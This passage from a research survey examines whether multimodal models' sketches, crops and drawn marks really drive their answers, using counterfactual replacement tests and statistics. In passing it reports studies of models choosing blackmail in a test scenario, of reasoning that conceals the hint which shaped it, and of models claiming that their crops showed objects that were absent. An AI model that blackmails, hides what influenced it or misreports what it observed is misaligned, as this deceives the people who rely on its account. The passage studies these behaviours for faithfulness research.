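Suppose that, before drawing, a model gives exit A in the small maze a probability of 0.6 and exit B 0.4, a gap of 0.2. With the real sketch, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8. With a sketch of an unrelated maze, they become 0.85 and 0.15, a gap of 0.7. The real sketch widens the gap by 0.6 and the unrelated one by 0.5, so the content of the real sketch contributes only 0.1. If we compared only the gaps before and after the real sketch, we would attribute the full 0.6 to the sketch. But 0.5 of that gain also appears with the wrong sketch, so it must have another source, such as the text that announced the drawing.

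The starting gap cancels out of the formula, leaving $g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{cf}}$, so VEG depends heavily on the choice of counterfactual. If the wrong sketch showed a convincing route to B, the gap might fall to −0.4 and VEG would be 1.2, even though the real sketch had not changed. Wang and colleagues avoid such misleading pictures by using crops from random places in the same image, and they average over three crops.

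VEG can only be calculated with the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't release. The researchers also measure these probabilities as if the model had to answer immediately, so VEG misses anything the model might have inferred from the picture in later text.

### Changes that cancel out

Suppose that a researcher corrupts the sketches for 100 questions and gets these results:

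| | Right with corrupted sketch | Wrong with corrupted sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Right with real sketch | 49 | 21 |
| Wrong with real sketch | 19 | 11 |

Accuracy falls only from 70% to 68%. The usual significance test for paired results like these is McNemar's test, which ignores the 60 questions in the 49 and 11 cells. It checks whether the other 40 split more unevenly than 40 tosses of a fair coin would. If $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the exact two-sided version is

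$$p = 2 \Pr\left(X \le \min(b, c)\right), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}\left(b + c, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

with $p$ set to 1 if the two counts are equal. For 21 and 19, $p$ is about 0.87, so the test finds nothing.

Yet at least 40 answers changed, and as many as 51 may have, because the 11 that stayed wrong could have moved from one wrong option to another. McNemar's test showed no clear shift toward right or wrong answers, but it does not test whether answers changed.

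Liu and colleagues use McNemar's test and, in an appendix, report changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately. The difference between the two is the effect on accuracy, here 0.19 − 0.21 = −0.02, and their sum is the flip rate, 0.40. Recording which option the model chose would also show changes from one wrong answer to another.

This kind of cancellation seems to occur in practice. Lu and colleagues compared the answers one unified model, Bagel-Zebra-CoT, gave with and without drawing. The two answers matched on only 46–79% of questions, depending on the benchmark, even where accuracy barely changed.

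Average VEG can hide changes in the same way if some pictures help and others mislead, so Wang and colleagues also count how many pictures have a large effect in either direction. Another option is the total variation distance, which *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* applies to photographs before and after the removal of an object:

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k \left| P(k) - P'(k) \right|$$

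Here $P$ and $P'$ are the probabilities of each option before and after the change. The distance is never negative, so opposite shifts can't cancel.

### Changes due to chance

If corrupting the sketches changes 40 of 100 answers, random sampling could still account for most of the changes, since both the text and the picture usually depend on it in part. If redrawing the sketches from new seeds also changes 38 answers, the corruption may have added almost nothing. If redrawing changes only 5, the corruption probably caused most of the 40 changes.

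The baseline rate of changed answers can be high. When Lu and colleagues had the unified model ThinkMorph redraw its sketches for a set of mazes, it gave the same route only 61.2% of the time. Some of that variation may come from the sketches themselves, because a new sketch may show a new route that the model then follows. To measure the randomness of the text alone, a researcher could keep the sketch and rerun only what comes after it.

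Liu and colleagues instead set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token. This removes most of the noise. But a fall in an option's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 then leaves the answer unchanged, so it helps to report a graded measure as well.

### Other ways a test can mislead

The text may already contain the plan shown in the sketch. With SketchVLM, for example, blanking the picture would leave the whole route in the text, so an unchanged answer would show only that the picture added nothing to the coordinates. Corrupting both together would reveal more. If the answer changes only when both are corrupted, the model was using each to make up for the loss of the other.

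In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), models reasoning in text also often recovered the right answer after a single important step was changed, apparently because other steps repeated the information. A model may also put back what a researcher removes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied written reasoning in a scenario where models could blackmail someone. All types of sentence seemed about equally important when the researchers removed a sentence once, but sentences that made a plan stood out as more important when they kept resampling until the removed idea no longer appeared anywhere. A model that can draw more than once might likewise redraw a deleted sketch.

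Some questions are settled before the sketch. If the gap is already 0.97, a picture can add at most 0.03. Wang and colleagues treat any gap above 0.95 as saturated and report those cases separately. A null result is correct for such a question, but a benchmark made up mostly of them could hide strong dependence on sketches in the few hard ones. Yan and colleagues try to remove easy questions beforehand by giving a model a detailed caption in place of the image and discarding any question it answers correctly in at least three of five attempts. The remaining questions are more likely to require the image, though they may not require a sketch.

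A corrupted sketch can also be so strange that it disrupts the model. In Lu and colleagues' tests on the visual benchmark MMVP, replacing ThinkMorph's pictures with noise lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, while leaving them out made almost no difference. The loss therefore seems to come from the noise itself and not from missing information. Models that can request more crops may respond to corrupted crops by requesting more until they reach a limit without answering. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated one test with a rule that forced an answer at the limit. One model's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, compared with 91.1% for normal crops, so failure to answer had caused most of the original drop.

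Strange changes can also hide an effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into models' reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail, and models tended to ignore or quickly override them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. For sketches, the closest equivalent would be to have the model redraw the same step many times and use a drawing that happens to show a different route.

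When a researcher edits the sketch with an image model, the editing itself may affect the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* controls for this in photographs by having the same editor reproduce the image without removing anything. Removing an object changed the answers more than reproducing the image did.

### What the results mean for faithfulness

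If replacing a sketch with a plausible but wrong one changes the model's answers more often than redrawing the original does, the model used the sketches on at least some questions. The evidence is stronger when the new answer matches the wrong sketch. If the model refuses to answer instead, the wrong sketch may only have disrupted its reasoning.

A positive result does not establish faithfulness. One scoring rule for written reasoning, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out, treats the two as the same:

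$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_{\text{corr}} \neq \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer with the original reasoning, $\hat{y}_{\text{corr}}$ is the answer after three dots replace that reasoning, and reasoning with a score of 1 counts as faithful. An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows why this criterion is too lenient. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the reasoning, sentence by sentence, into a prompt that had no hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint that had shaped it.

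Sketching a line through a wall because a colleague had suggested exit B would be a visual version of the same failure. Changing the sketch can't reveal this failure. Detecting it requires a test with a planted hint, such as the one Anthropic used on written reasoning.

If the traps above don't explain a null result, it is good evidence that the model didn't take its answers from the sketches. The sketches may still be accurate, since a sketch can correctly record a solution that the model reached without it. Lanham and colleagues similarly point out that written reasoning can be faithful even if the model produced it after settling on an answer. They also note that such tests can't be checked against the model's internal reasoning, because nobody has an independent view of it.

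Visual steps are *sufficient* if someone could work out the correct answer from them alone, but even sufficient steps may not affect the model's answer. In a visual search test in *SelfThinker* (2026), the trained model scored 96.5% when given only a picture meant as a visual thought, without the original image. When given the original image, it scored 99.0% with the picture and 98.9% without it.

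The strength of a null result also depends on how many answers changed. McNemar's exact test can't give a $p$-value below 0.05 with fewer than six changes between right and wrong, even if all of them go the same way. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effect sizes are consistent with the data. For three of ThinkMorph's benchmarks, Lu and colleagues could rule out a loss of more than 2.3 points from omitting the pictures.

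## Whether models use the pictures that tools return

Researchers have run most replacement tests on models that zoom. Such a model writes the coordinates of a rectangle, and a program crops that part of the image, enlarges it and returns it as a new picture. A crop shows part of an image that the model already has, so a model that ignores its crops might still rely on a drawing, which can add something new. The first two studies below test crops, and See2Think tests marks drawn on the image.

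### Wrong crops in DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner

Liu and colleagues tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning to zoom in on images. Their questions came from V\* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs, and from HR-Bench, which has even larger images in 4K and 8K versions. They counted only the questions on which a model zoomed.

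As described earlier, they either inserted a mistake into the text or replaced each crop with a wrong one, which overlapped the original by less than a tenth of the area the two covered together. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Benchmark | DeepEyes, wrong text | DeepEyes, wrong crops | Pixel-Reasoner, wrong text | Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
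| V\* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All six effects of wrong text are statistically significant, and none of the six effects of wrong crops is. On V\* Bench, wrong crops switched few answers between right and wrong, so the small net effects there are not the result of many changes cancelling out. DeepEyes lost a net two correct answers out of 191, with an exact $p$-value of 0.69, which is possible only if four answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The same calculation for Pixel-Reasoner gives four answers that went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, out of 183.

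Other kinds of corruption had no larger effect. When Liu and colleagues replaced the crops with random noise, accuracy on V\* Bench fell by 0.52 points for DeepEyes and rose by 0.55 for Pixel-Reasoner. When they masked only the target object inside the crop, accuracy fell by 0.52 points for DeepEyes and 1.09 for Pixel-Reasoner.

They also checked what the original crops showed. GPT-4o judged whether the crops supported the model's answer (relevance, which is close to agreement as defined earlier). It then tried to answer the question from the crops and their positions alone (sufficiency). The scores are percentages of questions:

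| Benchmark | DeepEyes, relevance | DeepEyes, sufficiency | Pixel-Reasoner, relevance | Pixel-Reasoner, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench | 50.0 | 59.4 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 38.1 | 44.1 | 32.4 | 41.6 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 24.5 | 25.8 | 21.9 | 34.0 |

DeepEyes got 89.0% of the V\* Bench questions right, so it often answered correctly when its crops did not contain the answer. The mismatch is largest for questions about the relative position of two objects, where DeepEyes got 86.8% right but its crops were sufficient for only 19.4%. On average its crops covered less than 1% of the image, which is rarely enough to show two objects. An insufficient crop may still help, since a model could identify one object in the crop and find the other in the full image. Human annotators agreed with the judge on about 90% of the V\* Bench cases.

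### Why a model might learn to ignore its crops

Liu and colleagues blame the training rewards, which models received for producing a crop even if it was wrong. As with ViLaSR, a model could get the full reward while ignoring its pictures. They trained the same starting model with several different rewards. With a reward for right answers and correct format, the crops were sufficient for 28.8% of V\* Bench questions. With a reward scheme modelled on Pixel-Reasoner's, which encourages zooming, the figure was 7.9%. The comparison supports their account of why the crops were poor, though it doesn't directly show why the models ignored them.

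Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, point to the training questions instead. They repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model throughout. Its accuracy on V\* Bench without any tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. At each stage, they also replaced the model's first crop with one that missed the target and checked whether the model's next piece of text described the target as visible. The rate of these false descriptions rose from 51.7% to 100% by the end of training.

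They hypothesize that many training questions can be answered without zooming, and that the number of such questions grows as the model improves. On these questions, a model isn't penalized for misreading the crop. Among released models, the rate of false claims was 98.8% for DeepEyes and 56.9% for Pixel-Reasoner. A third model, CodeV, was rewarded for zooming in on the right place. It rarely claimed to see an absent target, but it denied seeing the target in 87.9% of the crops that contained it. So rewarding correct crops is apparently not enough to make a model read them correctly. A sentence in the reasoning such as "the zoomed image shows a blue glove" is weak evidence that the glove is in the image.

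The crop may also be redundant. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Once Is Enough* that fine detail often survives the first encoding of the full image but gets lost among thousands of other image vectors in the later layers. At an intermediate layer, their method selects the vectors most relevant to the question and passes on only those, with a summary of the background. This raised the V\* Bench score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of DeepEyes, by 9.9 points without zooming or further training. They add that zooming is still necessary when the encoder has lost the detail altogether.

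### Random crops in six models

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues let the model write new text after each wrong crop. Each time a model asked to zoom in, they returned a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same image. They also ran each model with its tools switched off. The accuracies below, in percent, are for V\* Bench:

| Model | No tools | Normal crops | Random crops | Runs that hit the call limit with random crops |
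|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8% |

Random crops raised DeepEyes's accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered Mini-o3's by 64.2 points. The two models share a base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the difference must come from their later training or from how the researchers ran them.

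A question about the material of a glove shows how the models differed. DeepEyes guessed rubber and called the zoom tool to confirm. The test returned random pixels instead of the zoomed image, but DeepEyes wrote that the glove was "indeed" flexible, smooth and blue, and answered rubber. Mini-o3 received a random crop, detected that the glove was missing and requested another region. Further requests could not help because the test replaced every crop. Mini-o3's average number of calls per question rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and most runs reached the limit of 12 calls without an answer, which counted as wrong.

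When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at the limit, Qwen3-VL-4B's score rose from 38.2% to 69.6%, a recovery similar to the one described earlier for Qwen3-VL-8B. Missing answers therefore explain about two thirds of the drop for these two models. Mini-o3 recovered only to 36.6%, 51.2 points below its score with normal crops.

Wang and colleagues interpret the remaining drop as a loss of useful evidence, though they allow that other reactions may contribute. The scores without tools suggest that these other reactions contribute a lot. Mini-o3 got 82.3% right with no crops, so losing them should lower its score by only about 5 points. Most of the other 46 points of the drop probably come from a long series of irrelevant pictures misleading or distracting it. The test shows that Mini-o3 reacts strongly to what its crops contain, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how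 much useful information they normally provide.

The kind of corruption also affected scores. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with plain black pictures, about twice its score with random crops. In one run it treated the black picture as a technical fault and went back to the original image.

Thyme's small drop is weak evidence about how much it depends on its crops, because it zoomed in on only about one in ten V\* Bench questions, which left few crops to corrupt. With corrupted crops, Pixel-Reasoner lost only 2.1 points on V\* Bench, but it lost 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a benchmark of everyday scenes, and scored lower there than it did without tools. So a model can depend on its crops on one benchmark even if corrupting them barely changes its score on another.

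### What each crop contributed

For three of the models, Wang and colleagues also measured Visual Evidence Gain (VEG). As explained earlier, this compares how a real crop and a random one change the gap between the probability of the right option and that of its strongest rival. These are the results on V\* Bench:

| Measure | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap after the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
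| Change in the gap after a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Mean VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Mean VEG when the final answer was right | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Mean VEG when the final answer was wrong | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls with VEG above 0.1 or below −0.1 | 13% | 34% | 29% |
| Calls made when the gap was already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |

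DeepEyes became much more confident in the right answer after zooming, but a random crop had nearly the same effect as the real one, so little of the increase came from what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, random crops had no effect on average, so the whole gain came from the real crops. Qwen3-VL-8B often zoomed when it was already sure, which lowered its mean VEG. Without those calls, the mean was 0.55.

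DeepEyes and Mini-o3 have almost the same mean VEG, although random crops badly hurt Mini-o3's performance and left DeepEyes's unharmed. The distribution of VEG separates them better. Four fifths of DeepEyes's crops had practically no effect, compared with fewer than a third of Mini-o3's. Wang and colleagues call DeepEyes "structurally inactive", which slightly overstates it, since 13% of its crops shifted the gap by more than 0.1.

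The negative value for Qwen3-VL-8B means that, in runs that ended with a wrong answer, the real crops on average moved the model away from the right option.

### Four groups of runs

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort every run into one of four groups. A run with no zooming is "No-call". "Calling Without Looking" covers runs in which the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or in which no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. If some crop did help, but the model kept zooming after the gap had passed 0.95 or used up all its calls, the run is "Looking Without Planning". The rest are "Calibrated". The table shows each group's share on V\* Bench, with the accuracy gained by having tools and the part of it that came from Calibrated runs:

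| Model | No-call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Gain from tools (points) | Part from Calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

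They conclude that a minority of runs produces most of the gain, and they call the general benefit of zooming an illusion. Part of this result follows from how they define the groups. VEG measures movement towards the right answer, so a run can count as Calibrated only if a crop moved the model in that direction. It is unsurprising that those runs contain most of the improvement.

The definition also misclassifies some runs. If a crop makes a model confident in a wrong answer, the crop's VEG is strongly negative. If no other crop in that run helped, the run is classified as Calling Without Looking, even though the model used the crop. The 70.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B is therefore not the share of runs in which the crops made no difference.

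The models' written reasoning gives the label some independent support. It had already named the final answer before the first tool call in about 58% of the Calling Without Looking runs, compared with about 28% of the Calibrated runs.

### Marks and highlights drawn on the image

Yan and colleagues tested drawings in See2Think. Their 1,200 problems fall into 12 categories of 100, including geometry and chemistry diagrams, computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and photographs of everyday life. The model writes an instruction to highlight a region, draw a line, add a label or trace a path, and a separate renderer carries it out and returns the edited picture. The model can also zoom, so a few of the returned pictures are crops.

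Each model worked under four settings. It reasoned in text alone, wrote drawing instructions that nobody carried out, drew and received the picture, or drew and received a misleading picture. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that differed in meaning between the last two settings:

| Model | Text only | Instructions only | Drawing | Wrong drawing | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
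| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 52.0% |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 54.2% |

Drawing helped only o3, and by less than half a point. GPT-5.5's score fell the most, mainly on diagrams. In geometry, it scored 81% with text alone, 60% when it wrote drawing instructions that nobody carried out, and 46% when it received the drawings. More than half of the drop therefore occurred without any picture. The pictures may not explain all of the rest because, unlike the instructions-only prompt, the prompt for real drawing required a visual action in the first step, whether or not the problem called for one.

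To see where the process broke down, Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick the most important drawing step in each run and give it three scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Action relevance is whether the instruction targets something that matters for the problem. Render faithfulness is whether the picture shows what the instruction asked for, which is a different matter from faithfulness to the model's reasoning. Feedback uptake is whether the later text uses what the picture shows. The averages were:

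| Model | Action relevance | Render faithfulness | Feedback uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| o3 | 0.978 | 0.614 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.976 | 0.630 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.958 | 0.594 | 0.871 |

The models nearly always chose something sensible to mark, but the pictures often failed to show it properly. In one run, the renderer marked the wrong object. The renderer was a separate system, so these errors don't show a flaw in the model's reasoning, but they limit how much any model could gain from drawing. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest uptake but the lowest accuracy. Two people reviewed 240 of these judgments and found more than nine in ten at least partly reasonable on each score. On render faithfulness, however, one reviewer called 84% fully reasonable and the other 57%.

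### How to read the changed answers

Wrong drawings changed between 32.7% and 54.2% of answers but lowered accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.4 points. It is hard to tell whether this means the models depend heavily on their drawings and the changes mostly cancel out, because Yan and colleagues do not report how often answers change between two runs with normal drawings. That rate can be high, as it was for ThinkMorph's mazes.

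Several details suggest the baseline is high here as well. Most of the problems take free-form answers, so a model that doesn't know the answer can give a different wrong one each time. In the robot manipulation category, no model got more than 4% right in any setting, so nearly every change there was from one wrong answer to another. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also changed its answers least, and the least accurate, Qwen3-VL-32B, changed them most, as we would expect if many of the changes came from guessing. The two settings also seem to be separate runs, in which case the text and the drawing instructions could differ between them before any picture came back.

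The accuracy figures give clearer evidence of dependence, but only for the computer-generated 3D scenes:

| Model, 3D scenes only | Text only | Drawing | Wrong drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.5 | 77.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 57.0 | 40.0 |

On the 200 problems of this kind, o3's number of correct answers fell by 39. Random variation is very unlikely to explain a drop that large, or the drops of 13 and 17 points in two other models. On 2D diagrams and everyday scenes, the effect of wrong drawings ranged from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of nearly 3.

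Feedback uptake scores were a good indicator of how much a model's answers depended on its drawings only in the 3D scenes. In those scenes, wrong drawings lowered accuracy by 15.5 points when the judge gave an uptake score of 1, compared with 3.5 points when the score was 0. At a score of 1, wrong drawings lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points on 2D diagrams, and accuracy rose slightly on everyday scenes. A model may therefore write text that appears to use a drawing even when its answer would have been the same without it.

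An image-editing model made the wrong drawings. It was told to introduce misleading changes in the areas that matter for the problem, but when people checked 120 of the drawings, only 68 (56.7%) met all five criteria, which included looking plausible and altering something relevant. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points on those 68, which suggests that the overall figures understate the effect of a convincing wrong drawing. That estimate is rough, because a drop of 8.8 points on 68 cases is a net change of only six answers.

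The editing model could also change the scene itself. In one published example, it replaced a tie covered in brand logos with a plain patterned one, and Gemini 3.5 Flash no longer recognized a promotional display. Gemini had evidently relied on the returned picture, but it was misled by a change to the photograph rather than to the marks. To show that a model uses its own marks, a researcher would have to move or remove them and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

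### Why the results vary

Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested DeepEyes with different procedures, and both concluded that its answers on V\* Bench hardly depend on its crops. Mini-o3's collapse doesn't contradict this, because Mini-o3 is a different model with different training. The same model can also depend on its pictures more on one benchmark than on another, as Pixel-Reasoner's results show. Training can change how a model uses its pictures too, and Zhao and colleagues saw the false claims increase during training.

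The task probably matters because it determines what the model can get from the original image. Yan and colleagues point out that the relevant lines and labels in a geometry diagram are already easy to see. In a 3D scene with many similar objects, the model may have to find one object, find another in relation to it, and then count. Marking the right object could save the model from having to find it again, but if the mark is on the wrong object, every later step would build on that error. This explanation fits the results, though nobody has tested it directly.

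Models can depend on a picture even when it doesn't improve their accuracy, which explains much of the apparent conflict. In the 3D scenes, Gemini 3.5 Flash was exactly as accurate with drawings as without, yet wrong drawings lowered its accuracy by 13 points. It could reach the same answers from the original image, but it relied on the drawing when it had one. *Reframe* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for crops. It scored how strongly models' answers depended on the returned crops in V\* Bench, and measured how much tools changed accuracy over seven image benchmarks. DeepEyes scored 19.5 for dependence, and its tools raised its accuracy by 1.3 points. Its successor, DeepEyesV2, scored 41.9, but its tools lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

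## Sketches generated as images

A unified model generates the whole picture itself. The picture can therefore show things a crop can't, such as a route drawn through a maze, but it gives the reader no list of coordinates to check.

### Pictures built from discrete tokens

Li and colleagues' system, MVoT (Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought), generates both text and pictures one token at a time. An image tokenizer turns a picture into a sequence of entries from a codebook, a fixed list of $N$ visual patterns with a vector for each, and a detokenizer turns such a sequence back into pixels. The model handles text and image tokens in one sequence. It needs no extra step to read a picture back, because the picture's tokens are already in its context.

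Li and colleagues fine-tuned Anole-7B, an open model that could already alternate between text and images, on three grid tasks. Each question shows a starting position and lists some moves, and the model has to work out where they lead rather than find a route itself. In the maze task, it chooses which of four marked places the walker reaches. In MiniBehavior, it predicts whether an agent manages to carry a printer to a table. In FrozenLake, it predicts whether a character reaches the goal or falls into a hole. Each task has between 5,007 and 6,846 training examples, with a correct picture after each move.

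Ordinary training treats all wrong tokens alike, even though some look almost the same as the right one. Li and colleagues therefore added a *token discrepancy loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{MSE}(e_i, e_k)\, P_i(k)$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of the correct token at position $i$, $e_k$ is the vector of codebook entry $k$, and $P_i(k)$ is the probability the model gives to that entry. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two vectors. Suppose the correct token is pale grey floor, and the alternatives are a darker grey with an MSE of 0.1 and red with an MSE of 2. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.23. If it swaps the probabilities of darker grey and red, the loss rises to 0.61. The ordinary loss depends only on the 0.6, so it is the same in both cases.

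These are the accuracies in percent after training:

| Method | Maze | MiniBehavior | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 71.7 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Reason in text, with coordinates and a written layout | 97.9 | 98.1 | 61.5 |
| MVoT | 93.0 | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| MVoT without the token discrepancy loss | 74.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |

MVoT's drawings helped most where the model couldn't describe the scene reliably in words. Text reasoning did better than MVoT on the two tasks with simple layouts, but on FrozenLake its accuracy fell from 94.0% on three-by-three grids to 39.1% on six-by-six grids, while MVoT stayed above 83% on every size. Most of text reasoning's mistakes there (90.8%) came from writing the wrong coordinates for holes.

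Li and colleagues argue that reasoning is easier to follow in pictures than in coordinates that a reader has to match against an image. This is plausible for small grids, but they did not test it with readers. They did check whether the pictures were correct. In the maze task, the correct pictures before the first error covered 94.5% of the moves on average.

*Imagine while Reasoning in Space* gives only indirect evidence that MVoT's answers depend on the pictures it generates, because it did not replace pictures while keeping the earlier steps fixed. When the model was trained without the token discrepancy loss, the share of maze pictures that showed the move correctly fell from 93.4% to 63.9%, and accuracy fell by 18 points. We would expect this drop in accuracy if the answers came from the pictures, but the two models were trained separately and may differ in other ways. GPT-4o scored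 46.6% on FrozenLake with text reasoning and 80.2% when it received MVoT's pictures. The pictures therefore contain useful information, though this doesn't show that MVoT itself uses it.

### Pictures made by denoising

In *ThinkMorph*, Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name from the unified model Bagel-7B. It makes pictures by removing noise. Its training set has 24,990 questions on four kinds of task. Each worked example runs from text to a picture and back to text. The picture shows rearranged pieces for a jigsaw, a red route for a maze, a red box around an object for a visual search, or highlighted regions for a chart. Other teams have trained Bagel on Zebra-CoT, a general collection of interleaved text-and-image reasoning, or on MathCanvas, which covers geometry diagrams.

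When ThinkMorph produces a marker that opens an image, it stops writing and starts from random noise $\epsilon$. In training, the model has seen mixtures of noise and a real picture $x_0$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

A network learns to predict the direction from picture to noise, $\epsilon - x_0$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and takes about 50 small steps in the opposite direction until $t = 0$. These steps operate on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The model encodes the finished picture again before it continues writing. *LatentUM* (2026) argues that decoding to pixels and re-encoding adds errors.

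The training loss has one term for the picture and one for the text, and neither measures whether the later text depends on the picture. *How and What to Imagine?* (2026) found that after standard training, another unified model made little use of the pictures it had generated.

Gu and colleagues measured the benefit of drawing by training separate versions of Bagel to reason in text, in pictures, or in both interleaved. On VSP, a benchmark of grid mazes with holes to avoid, the text version scored 49.2%, the picture version 85.5% and the interleaved version 86.7%. The interleaved version also did best on jigsaws and visual search, but the text version did slightly better on charts (81.7% against 79.8%). They attribute the gains to what can be seen in the pictures, such as mismatches between rearranged jigsaw pieces or the safety of a route marked with arrows. As with MVoT, though, they compared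 separately trained models.

ThinkMorph also generated kinds of images that were not in its training examples, most often enlargements. It generated a close-up of a bell pepper, for example, when asked whether the pepper was red or yellow. Unlike the crops that DeepEyes receives, this close-up is a newly generated image, so its colour and detail could be wrong even if the photograph is clear.

### Changing only ThinkMorph's picture

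Lu and colleagues ran the replacement tests described earlier on ThinkMorph, with the question and the text before the picture fixed. VisPuzzle and BLINK-Jigsaw are jigsaw tasks, and MMVP asks about visual details that models often miss. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a change that they do not report:

| Benchmark | Own picture | No picture | Grey picture | Copy of the input | Random noise |
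|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSP | 72.2 | 24.2 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 20.3 |
| VisPuzzle | 71.8 | 71.5 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 69.0 |
| BLINK-Jigsaw | 63.3 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 59.3 |
| MMVP | 81.3 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 73.0 |
| ChartQA | 75.7 | 74.8 | – | – | – |
| V\* Bench | 58.1 | 64.9 | – | – | – |

Lu and colleagues call ThinkMorph's pictures "causal" on VSP, where accuracy fell by 48 points without them. Replacing them with a grey picture or a copy of the maze lowered accuracy about as much, so the benefit came from what ThinkMorph had drawn and not from extra computation or another look at the input. The test doesn't show whether ThinkMorph's answer would follow a picture that clearly showed a wrong route.

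The pictures were "decorative" on MMVP, ChartQA, and the two jigsaw tasks, where omitting them changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change, but few answers changed on MMVP or the jigsaw tasks. ThinkMorph gave the same answer with and without its picture on 95% to 97% of those questions, about as often as it repeated an answer after redrawing the picture from new noise. On ChartQA, it gave the same answer with and without the picture 78.6% of the time, but even two text-only runs agreed only 86% of the time.

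ThinkMorph wrote its answer before generating a sketch for 41% of BLINK-Jigsaw questions and 28% of MMVP questions, and it kept that answer 98% of the time. For the remaining questions, it wrote no answer beforehand, but the sketch still made almost no difference overall. It may have reached an answer internally before sketching, as the text models that Cox and colleagues tested often did, or it may have found the same answer in the original image after sketching.

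On V\* Bench, the "harmful" case, accuracy was 6.8 points higher without the picture. This is also evidence that the model depends on the picture, because a picture it ignored could not have misled it. ThinkMorph's accuracy was higher still, at 71.7%, when it answered directly without reasoning.

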